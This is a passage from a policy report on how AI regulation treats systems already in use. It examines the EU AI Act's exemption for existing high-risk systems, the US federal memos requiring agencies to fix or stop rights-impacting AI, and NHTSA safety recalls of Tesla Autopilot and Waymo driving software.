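| Exemption covers high-risk systems released before | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (use) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by | 2 August 2030 | unchanged |
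| AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if released before August 2027, must comply by | 31 December 2030 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| Generative systems released before August 2026 must mark their output from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The exemption also covers sales after the cut-off. Under Recital 39 of the amendment (recitals are the official reasons printed before a law's articles), a provider that makes one lawful sale before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sells a hiring filter to one customer in November 2027 could sell it to 500 more in 2031. Cooley's *Proposed 'Digital Omnibus on AI' Will Impact Businesses' AI Compliance Roadmaps* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the draft,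 called this a significant divergence from the EU's approach to hardware, where each unit normally has to meet the rules in force when it goes on sale.

The number of exempt systems in use could therefore grow for years after the rules begin. Nobody will have a list of them, because exempt providers do not have to register their systems in the EU's database either.

Employers and banks that use an exempt system are exempt along with its provider. This exemption is broader than it needed to be, because several of the Act's duties for deployers, such as appointing a competent person to oversee the system and telling workers about it, require no change to the software. The EU could have applied these duties to old systems from the start, much as some of the American wiring rules of 1897 could apply to old generating stations.

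### Whether the cut-off moved

Before lawmakers adopted the amendment, commentators disagreed about whether postponing the high-risk rules would also postpone the cut-off for the exemption. If the cut-off had stayed at 2 August 2026, a hiring filter released in March 2027 would have had to comply with those rules in December 2027.

The amended article replaces the fixed date with "the date of application of Chapter III", which contains the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, this means 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

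Recital 39 refers to systems released before "the relevant provisions" apply, and for a provider of a hiring filter those are plainly the high-risk duties. A lawyer might try to argue for an earlier date, because the cut-off is clumsily worded and one section of Chapter III, about the bodies that carry out assessments, has applied since August 2025.

The change gave companies 16 more months to release exempt systems of the first kind and two more years for AI in products. It also removed a gap in the old timetable, which set the cut-off for products a year before the product rules began. Under the old dates, AI in a hospital scanner released in January 2027 would have had to comply that August, but it is now exempt.

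### What counts as a significant change

Article 111 does not define a "significant change", but according to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, the term means the same in substance as "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

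This definition fits exempt systems badly. Most will never have had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to check a new change against. It is also unclear how a change can affect the compliance of a system that never had to comply. Authorities will probably consider whether the change would affect compliance if the requirements applied, but a court may have to decide.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a hiring tool. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and the paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The hiring tool has had an assessment, but the paper's examples are still useful for exempt systems.

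Suppose a bank retrains its credit scorer every quarter on its latest loans, using the same inputs and method. Under *Recital 128* of the AI Act, changes in a system that keeps learning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them. An exempt scorer has not been assessed, so the bank can't rely on this directly. It would have to argue that fresh data does not change the design. That argument is convincing if the scorer behaves much as before, but less so if the approval rate for applicants under 25 drops from 60 to 45 percent.

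The bank may not know in advance which will happen. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that could put limits in advance on how far further training would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted anyone would develop one soon. The bank could still test the retrained scorer before using it, and keep the old one if the results had shifted too much.

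Replacing the base model behind a product is much more likely to count as a change that ends its exemption. For example, a vendor might keep selling a hiring tool under the same name but swap the language model inside it for a newer one. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that can make a system new, and the language model has far more influence than the operating system on who gets an interview. CERRE treats the swap as an open case because a provider might have planned for it in its conformity assessment, but the vendor of an exempt tool has no such assessment.

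A changed prompt may or may not be a significant change. Correcting a spelling mistake in a model's standing instructions would not be. CERRE lists revised prompts that "unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may affect a system's risks, so an instruction to judge video interviews as well as CVs could easily qualify. The haulage company's instruction to "prefer recent graduates" would add no capability, but it should probably count too, because it could exclude older applicants and the high-risk requirements cover bias.

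A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. An employer could therefore take on a vendor's full duties by typing one sentence into a hiring tool's prompt. An authority would be unlikely to find out unless a rejected applicant complained and somebody had kept the old prompt.

In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not qualify, similar to those the EU already has for software in medical devices. Such lists would help vendors most with small, frequent changes, where a lawyer's opinion could cost more than the change.

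### The arguments over the exemption

Lawmakers wanted legal certainty, time for companies to adapt and no interruption for people who rely on existing systems. A bank that lawfully bought a credit-scoring system in 2025 could not have required it to meet technical standards that were still unfinished. Those standards were still late in 2026, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. According to the amendment's recitals, keeping the old date would have risked a significant rise in costs. ITPro reported in May 2026 that industry welcomed the postponement.

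The lack of standards is a good reason to wait, as New York's missed 1885 deadline for burying its wires showed. But it justifies a later deadline for old systems, not a lasting exemption, because providers can test those systems once the standards exist. Cost is a better argument for a lasting exemption. A developer that kept no records of its training data in 2023 may find it very expensive to document that data in 2029.

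Even with the new dates, the standards could be unfinished when the duties begin in December 2027. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but apply whether or not the standards are finished.

Critics call the exemption a loophole, because a company can avoid the requirements by releasing its system before the cut-off. Companies whose systems would need the most work to comply have the most to gain from doing this. An applicant rejected in 2032 by a filter from 2027 would then have no more protection under the high-risk rules than an applicant has today. Other laws would still apply, including those on discrimination and data protection, and the EU's product liability law may make a provider pay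 for some kinds of harm. But compensation comes only after the harm that a conformity assessment is meant to prevent.

The 2030 deadline for public authorities makes the open-ended exemption harder to defend. Lawmakers justified the deadline by the need for public accountability, which is a fair reason to treat a welfare office more strictly than a shop. But a bank's credit-scoring system can affect someone's life as much as many official decisions do. If a vendor can bring an old system up to standard for a city council by 2030, it could presumably do the same for a bank, perhaps a few years later.

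### The marking deadline of 2 December 2026

One AI Act deadline for existing systems has already passed. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, for example with a hidden watermark. This duty applied immediately to systems released since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers gave older systems until 2 December 2026, an extension of four months rather than the six the Commission had proposed.

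The duty reached older systems on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect the same day. It carries higher fines and does not exempt older systems.

Some providers had prepared well before the deadline. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. Other providers may have been unsure what to do, since the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking when the deadline arrived (凤凰网科技, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). The same Chinese news report describes an enforcement office in Poland that opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, fine them and order them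 to stop using a system.

The AI Office itself supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, including many of the most popular chatbots. It can demand access to a system, order changes, and impose a penalty for each day a company delays complying.

There appear to be no published compliance figures from the first few days, no reported fines, and no full list of generative systems on the EU market from which to calculate a completion rate. Four months should still have been enough for a large provider of hosted systems to add marking, because it can do so for all its customers at once.

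### How rules for new equipment keep old equipment in use

Strict rules that apply only to new equipment can make owners keep old equipment longer. Economists call this new-source bias, because American air pollution law calls power stations and factories "sources".

The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the effect for cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). In 1981 the American limit on carbon monoxide from new cars fell from 7.0 to 3.4 grams per mile. Meeting the lower limit made new cars more expensive, so some drivers would keep their old ones longer. Gruenspecht calculated that the stricter standards could raise total emissions for the first few years.

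Each new car emitted 3.6 grams per mile less than the earlier standard allowed. A car built before the first federal standards emitted roughly 80 grams per mile. If the higher price of new cars led one driver to keep such a car instead of buying one that met the 1980 limit, the extra 73 grams per mile would cancel the gain from about 20 new cars driven the same distance. The extra pollution ends when the old car is scrapped, while the new cars stay cleaner throughout their lives, so the standards may still reduce pollution in the long run.

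Power stations last much longer. Under rules from the late 1970s, new American coal plants had to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke, but many older plants could keep running without the equipment to do this. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted about 3.6 times as much per unit of electricity as newer ones.

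Those figures measure how much pollution came from old plants, but not how many of those plants would have closed under equal rules. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied that question in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), using data on 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter rules for new plants had increased the average age of the utilities' equipment, but they did not find a statistically significant increase in emissions as a result. At least for those years, there is therefore better evidence that the rules delayed the replacement of plants than that the delay increased pollution.

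Old plants could also lose their exemption if the owner made a major modification, much as an AI system can under Article 111. In 1999 the US government sued seven utilities over work on coal plants that the companies said was routine maintenance. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that the rule discouraged owners in New York State from modifying old plants, but found little evidence that it delayed closures. This suggests that AI vendors may leave exempt systems unimproved, which could matter as much as customers keeping them longer.

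### An invented choice between two hiring systems

Suppose a retailer in Lyon, planning five years ahead, pays €20,000 a year in 2028 for an exempt hiring system (all figures here are invented). A newer system would save its recruiters work worth €9,000 a year, but switching would cost €15,000 in training and setup. The newer system would cost €24,000 a year without any high-risk rules and €32,000 with them, because testing and documentation add €8,000.

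| Rules that apply | Old system, per year | New system, per year | Gain from switching over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20,000 | €24,000 | €10,000 |
| New system only | €20,000 | €32,000 | minus €30,000 |
| Both systems | €28,000 | €32,000 | €10,000 |

With no rules, the retailer would pay €4,000 more a year for the new system and save €9,000. Over five years it would gain €25,000, more than the cost of switching. If the rules apply only to the new system, the retailer pays €12,000 more a year to save the same €9,000, so it keeps the old one. If the old system also had to comply, at the same extra cost of €8,000 a year, switching would again save money. The retailer keeps the old system because only the new one has to comply, not simply because compliance is expensive.

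The table leaves out the applicants. If the old system wrongly rejects 30 qualified people a year and the new one would reject 10, keeping the old one means 100 more wrongful rejections over five years. The retailer has little reason to count these applicants, because it will probably never find out who they were.

Compliance could cost much less than €8,000 per customer, since a vendor can spread the cost of one assessment over all the product's customers. If compliance added only €1,000 a year in this example, switching would still be worthwhile. New-source bias should therefore be weakest for popular hosted products and strongest for specialised systems with few customers.

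### Whether fast turnover of AI weakens the effect

A coal plant can run for fifty years, but companies often replace AI models within a year or two. If a third of the remaining exempt systems changed significantly each year, 13 percent would still be exempt after five years. At 3 percent a year, a rate more typical of power stations, 86 percent would still be exempt.

A vendor whose product is built on a hosted model may lose the exemption without choosing to. Model providers regularly retire old versions, which forces vendors to switch to another model. If replacing the base model counts as a significant change, the product then has to meet the high-risk requirements. A hiring tool released in November 2027 to beat the cut-off might stay exempt for only two years.

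Turnover will be much less effective at ending the exemption for systems that nobody has to change. A lender can run a credit scorer from 2024 on its own server for as long as the server works, and a company that downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same copy. The systems that stay exempt longest are therefore likely to be the least maintained. The vendor of a hosted product can also sell an unchanged, exempt version to customers who want a low price and a compliant version to everyone else, at least until the exempt version's base model goes out of service.

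Fast turnover also means that a vendor must decide more often whether to make an upgrade that would end its exemption. The owner of a coal plant might consider a major modification once in twenty years, while an AI vendor may consider a better model every few months. Each time, the vendor can avoid the cost of compliance by keeping its old model. Turnover was fast when upgrades didn't add compliance costs, and it may slow once they do.

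## The order to US federal agencies to fix or stop the AI they use

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued a memo that came about as close to requiring a retrofit as any AI rule has. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, gave federal agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, "or else stop using" whatever did not comply. It covered existing systems as well as new ones, whereas the EU exempted the AI that many companies were already using.

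After the change of president, OMB's new director replaced the earlier memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo, dated 3 April 2025, kept the choice between fixing and stopping, but merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gave agencies 365 days to comply. This extended the deadline by sixteen months, to 3 April 2026. Neither memo's minimum practices applied to the intelligence agencies.

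### What agencies had to do

Both memos covered AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. M-25-21 lists uses that are presumed to qualify, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who keeps a benefit.

| Practice | What it required for a system already in use | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, risks and data | Adds costs and the signature of an official who accepts the risk |
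| Testing | Show that the system works in real conditions | Now called "pre-deployment testing" |
| Independent review | Have officials who did not develop the system check it | Now part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Watch for harm and declining performance, with a human review at least yearly | Reviews only have to be "periodic" |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and manage its risks | Little change |
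| Human oversight | Decide which actions need a person, and provide a fail-safe | Little change |
| Bias testing | Compare performance across demographic groups and correct harmful disparities | No separate requirement, though the assessment must cover planned steps against discrimination |
| Public feedback | Consult the people affected | Offer users and the public a way to comment |

M-25-21 also requires agencies to give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can do most of this work without changing the software, although a bad test result may make changes necessary.

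M-24-10 let an agency that could not comply in time ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. The agency's own chief AI officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". M-25-21 kept the waivers and exempted pilot programs of limited scale and duration.

### One system's path through the rules

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using software called Hurricane Score in February 2019. It scored people who had to check in with ICE through monitoring technology after their release from detention. A score of five meant a high estimated risk that the person would abscond, and one meant a low risk. The score was based partly on how often the person had broken the monitoring program's rules and how long they had been in it. Officers were supposed to treat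 the score as one factor among many.

Hysen, the department's chief AI officer, classed the software as rights-impacting, so it had to comply by December 2024 "or be shut down" (*AI at DHS*, 2024). Reviewers looked at its purpose, risks, data, test results and user training, and found that it had not been tested enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared the software's scores with records of who had absconded. They found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, and Hysen concluded that the software complied. ICE was to keep repeating the test.

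The deadline had forced a test that ICE should have run years earlier. But Hysen's account gives no error rates, so outsiders could not check the result. Equal accuracy also offers limited reassurance, because a tool that was wrong 40 percent of the time for every group would pass the test.

ICE retired Hurricane Score in the first half of 2026 without a public explanation, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The rule may have led ICE to retire it sooner, but there is no evidence either way.

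ICE also used the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain certain people after an immigration arrest. Hysen did not consider it AI, so the memo did not apply to it, even though a recommendation to detain someone seems at least as serious as a score about absconding.

### Extensions at the first deadline

DHS reported 29 systems in operation that affected rights or safety. Of these, 24 complied by mid-December 2024, and OMB had given the other five until December 2025.

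Extensions were common across the government, probably covering about 59 percent of AI uses affecting rights or safety. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reported that 206 uses had received extensions, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) put the final total of such uses at 351. The CIO Council's reference counted only 227 on 16 December 2024, but the 206 probably included uses that joined the public list later. Otherwise, only 21 uses in the entire government would have lacked an extension, fewer than the 24 at DHS alone.

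In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), nevertheless wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". She reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the uses affecting rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Extensions could still have been widespread, because a system needed one if it lacked even a single practice. The figures suggest that agencies had done much of the work, though all of them came from the agencies themselves.

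When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching off a system would interrupt critical services. New York could turn off its electric street lamps in 1889 because it still had gas lamps, but an agency may have no such backup. OMB had said that it would not renew any extension, but this was never tested because Vought replaced the memo eight months before the extensions were due to expire.

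### What happened in April 2026

The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, but many entries on safeguards were blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file, found only 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process, and no answer about appeals for 317. A blank does not prove an agency skipped the work, and the 445 include systems that were not yet in operation and did not have to comply.

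FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they had done:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and retired four others or moved them back to development.
- The Department of Labor said that it had paused or stopped anything that fell short, without giving a number.
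- NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
- The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one system and had not met all the requirements for another.
- DHS and the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

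DHS posted its update in July, three months late. It had retired three high-impact uses: a tool for screening job applicants' résumés, a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water, and Hurricane Score. ICE had also moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status and deleted the reader's safeguard entries, though the tool had been operating since September 2025. If the reader met the conditions for a pilot, the change in status made it exempt without anyone switching it off.

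There is no official count of the systems that agencies stopped using because of the rule. The updates at Veterans Affairs and DHS, plus one retirement at the State Department, give a total of eight high-impact uses that agencies retired or took out of operation, about 2 percent of the 445. Some of the eight may have ended for other reasons. The blank entries make it hard to believe that the number is low because nearly everything else complied.

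M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone flagged by a non-compliant system probably could not sue under it. OMB can demand a report but would need the agency's cooperation to get the software switched off. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements for two years, since March 2024.

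### Agencies classify their own systems

An agency that decides its AI is not high-impact does not have to follow the minimum practices. At DHS, Hysen decided that 27 uses did not count as affecting rights or safety, although M-24-10 presumed they did. One was a network of surveillance towers that detect people near the border, which he excluded because border agents review every alert before acting. He still required the minimum practices for the towers because of public interest in them. In the 2025 inventories, agencies across the government listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

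Agencies often justified these decisions by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. M-24-10 already used that phrase, although Brookings presents the test as a change from 2024. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says the test is hard to apply because such systems usually inform a person who then decides. She suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

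Friedler's test would cover cases that the current one can miss. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. An FBI employee may make the final decision about each threat, but a threat that the software ranks last might get little attention. But her test could also cover so many tools that agencies would spend their time assessing trivial ones. For example, DHS has software that warns applicants when an uploaded photo is too poor to print on a card. Applicants can ignore the warning, so the software hardly needs an appeal process.

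After the change of administration, 85 percent of the matched uses that had counted as rights- or safety-impacting became high-impact. But the rules for downgrading a use became looser. M-24-10 reserved the decision for the chief AI officer, who had to base it on a documented risk assessment. M-25-21 lets another "appropriate agency official" decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. In 2026, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no public reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in.

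Agencies have barely used waivers, which look like the more obvious loophole because agencies also grant them internally. DHS issued none in 2024. In April 2026 FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document-search tool that it did not class as high-impact. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days, so an agency may find it easier to reclassify a system or leave the entry blank.

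### Testing software that somebody else made

Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72 percent of the federal AI uses in operation whose developer it could identify. An agency may therefore have to assess a model without seeing its code or training data. In that case, both memos tell the agency to send test questions to the system and study the answers, or to give test data to the vendor and obtain the results. These tests can show that a translation tool makes mistakes, but not what data the vendor trained it on.

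The five extensions at DHS covered tools that included a translation app and software for searching social media. The department needed more information from vendors about the tools' training data, accuracy and monitoring. M-24-10 required agencies that could not get the data to obtain an adequate description of it from the vendor. But the memo bound only agencies, and it suggested that they ask vendors to help "voluntarily" before the deadline. Agencies do have some leverage as customers, because they can refuse to renew a contract or stop using a product without the vendor's consent. The CPSC could not do the same with aluminium wiring, because the wire was in other people's homes.

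Sometimes an agency uses AI that another agency operates with a vendor. ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. CBP operates the matching models and uses a vendor, NEC. ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, according to its entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. ICE can still check in the field whether the matches are right, and a mistake there could lead to somebody's detention.

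ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after M-25-21 appeared. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished the impact assessment. M-25-21 requires an assessment before an agency deploys any high-impact system, but it also gave agencies a year to implement its required practices. That transition period was meant for old systems, but it also made it easier to introduce a new one without the checks.

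### The case for keeping a list

The inventories are arguably the most useful result so far, because an agency cannot fix or stop a system it does not know it has. During 2024, DHS searched its offices for unlisted AI and reviewed everything already on its list. Its inventory grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 in December 2024, even after it merged similar entries, and it recorded 54 details for each use, up from 17.

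Outsiders can also compare one year's list with the next. Analysts who did this noticed the erased safeguard entries at CBP, and noticed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public list showed it in operation. The EU will have no comparable list of exempt AI.

Changes in the number of AI uses that agencies report are a poor measure of how fast they are adopting AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent because it starts from an early count of 1,757 for 2024. The increase from the final 2024 count of 2,133 is 69 percent. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects. The lists also omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and some entries lack the permanent identifiers needed to follow a system from year to year.

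The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has found more basic problems with agencies' AI inventories. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were really AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). FedScoop reported from the same audit that the agency had been using machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs since at least 2021, and that an internal list from 2024 contained 21 uses of AI. The agency's first public inventory, published in March 2026, contained seven.

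Listing a system as high-impact also creates work for the agency, which gives officials a reason to leave it out or describe it as minor. GAO's findings concern what agencies list, and there does not appear to be a published audit of whether they carried out the minimum practices. Auditors could first compare the inventories with purchase records, then repeat some of the tests agencies say they have done.

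## Safety recalls of Tesla and Waymo driving software

Carmakers can correct driving software in cars already on the road, whereas an American federal agency can stop using a vendor's AI but often cannot correct it. American law can require carmakers to do this through a recall, which obliges a manufacturer to repair, replace or refund products it has already sold. Tesla has sent new Autopilot software to almost 99 percent of the two million cars in one recall, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has repeatedly updated every affected car in its fleet. Even after these updates, some cars from both companies continued to have the kinds of incident that had led to the recalls.

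### From investigation to update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. Its defects office starts with a preliminary evaluation of crashes or complaints. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, running its own tests and demanding more data from the company. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first. The manufacturer then files a report stating how many vehicles have the defect, how the company learned of it and how it will remedy the problem.

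A manufacturer can file a recall before the remedy is ready. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA noted in its reply that the remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

After filing, the manufacturer writes to owners and tells NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has corrected. If NHTSA suspects the remedy is inadequate, it can open another investigation, called a recall query.

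Owners have to take a car with a mechanical fault to a garage, but a car can download a software fix over a network. Waymo owns its cars, so it doesn't have to write to owners, and it can finish the update before the recall formally begins. In December 2025 it recalled cars because they could pass stopped school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, it had already updated all of them between 5 and 17 November.

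### How many vehicles get the remedy

The figures below come from the companies' filings with NHTSA. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers Autopilot, its *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026) covers steering wheels that could come off, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

| Recall | Remedy | Vehicles | Share corrected |
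|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | Software update | 2,031,220 | 89.7% by May 2024, 98.8% by January 2026 |
| Tesla steering wheels, 2023 | Work on the car | 137 | 77% by July 2025, 100% by July 2026 |
| Waymo freeway driving, June 2026 | Software update | 3,871 | 100% of driverless cars by 29 June 2026 |

After eight quarterly reports, the software recall's completion rate was 22 percentage points higher than the steering-wheel recall's, even though a loose steering wheel should worry owners more than almost any other fault. The steering-wheel recall covered only 137 cars, so it is weak evidence about garage repairs in general. But the difference is in the expected direction, since a garage repair takes up the owner's time and a software update takes almost none.

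The Autopilot recall still had 23,728 uncorrected cars in January 2026. Tesla's reports list none of the two million recalled cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe because the oldest date from 2012. Some of the uncorrected cars have probably left American roads, so the true completion rate may be slightly higher than 98.8 percent. The completion rate for voluntary repairs to aluminium wiring was much lower.

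The completion rate measures only how many cars received the new software. An electrician replacing a bad joint in a house can reach it, repair it and test the repair in one visit. A carmaker, by contrast, can update two million cars with software that doesn't fix the defect. Even if the software does fix it, the carmaker may not be able to prove that.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered stationary emergency vehicles.

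By August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside nearly 400 of them because Autopilot was not fully engaged, another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

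NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Yet in about four fifths of the incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, which suggests the requirements were too weak.

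In another 111 crashes, drivers seemed to have switched off Autosteer without realising it. Turning the wheel by hand cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while drifting out of its lane. Of the 55 crashes in this group that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver turning the wheel. The last main group was 145 crashes in which cars lost their grip, for instance on wet roads.

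NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with so much freedom to use the software. It criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the car can drive itself.

Tesla did not accept this analysis. It said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was recalling the cars voluntarily "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, though it conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December 2023 and was installing the new software in cars on its production lines two days later. The investigation had taken 28 months, so remote updating sped up only the last part of the process.

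### What the update changed

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. In that mode, turning the wheel by hand also cancelled cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was more likely to realise that Autosteer was off.
- Autopilot checked more strictly that drivers were paying attention as they approached traffic controls on roads other than highways.
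- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. Depending on whether the car had a working cabin camera, this happened after three or five forced shutdowns.
- Warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y.

Tesla counted a car as corrected once it had the new software, but the remedy varied between cars, partly because some lacked a cabin camera. The first of the five changes was the most direct response to the 111 crashes in which drivers had cancelled the automatic steering by accident, but it was off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to turn it on in a menu. None of the changes altered the name Autopilot.

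In Fortune (2024), the safety researcher Phil Koopman criticised the optional setting and doubted that much analysis had gone into proving the changes would improve safety. Tesla may have left the setting off because drivers used to two pulls might be confused if one pull did something different. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the decision and say how many cars had the setting on.

### Twenty crashes after the update

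NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall. By then it had identified 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip, and five happened after drivers accidentally cancelled the automated steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries or deaths in any of the 20 crashes.

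The agency's vehicle test centre had compared the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the car began to warn the driver. That is a serious weakness in a remedy for inattention, although the result does not apply to cars whose cameras can see the driver.

The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. They show that the update did not prevent every accident, which no remedy could be expected to do, but they don't establish whether it prevented many. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, and the later count works out at fewer than five a month. The lower rate isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the later count was preliminary and left out cars that did not yet have the update, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

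NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing mileage, week by week, for cars with and without the remedy. This could allow a useful comparison, because for some weeks both groups of cars were on the road in the same traffic and weather. The comparison becomes less reliable as more cars are updated, because few cars without the remedy remain and their owners may be unusual. A company could solve this by updating a random half of its cars first and comparing crashes for a few weeks, but the other half would then have a known defect for longer.

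The crash records are also incomplete. Tesla learns of crashes mostly when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police reported in 2021. A company can therefore miss a crash even when it knows exactly which software version is in the car.

The recall query does not appear to have a closing notice, which would mean it has been open for more than two and a half years. During that time, Tesla reported 98.8 percent completion of the recall.

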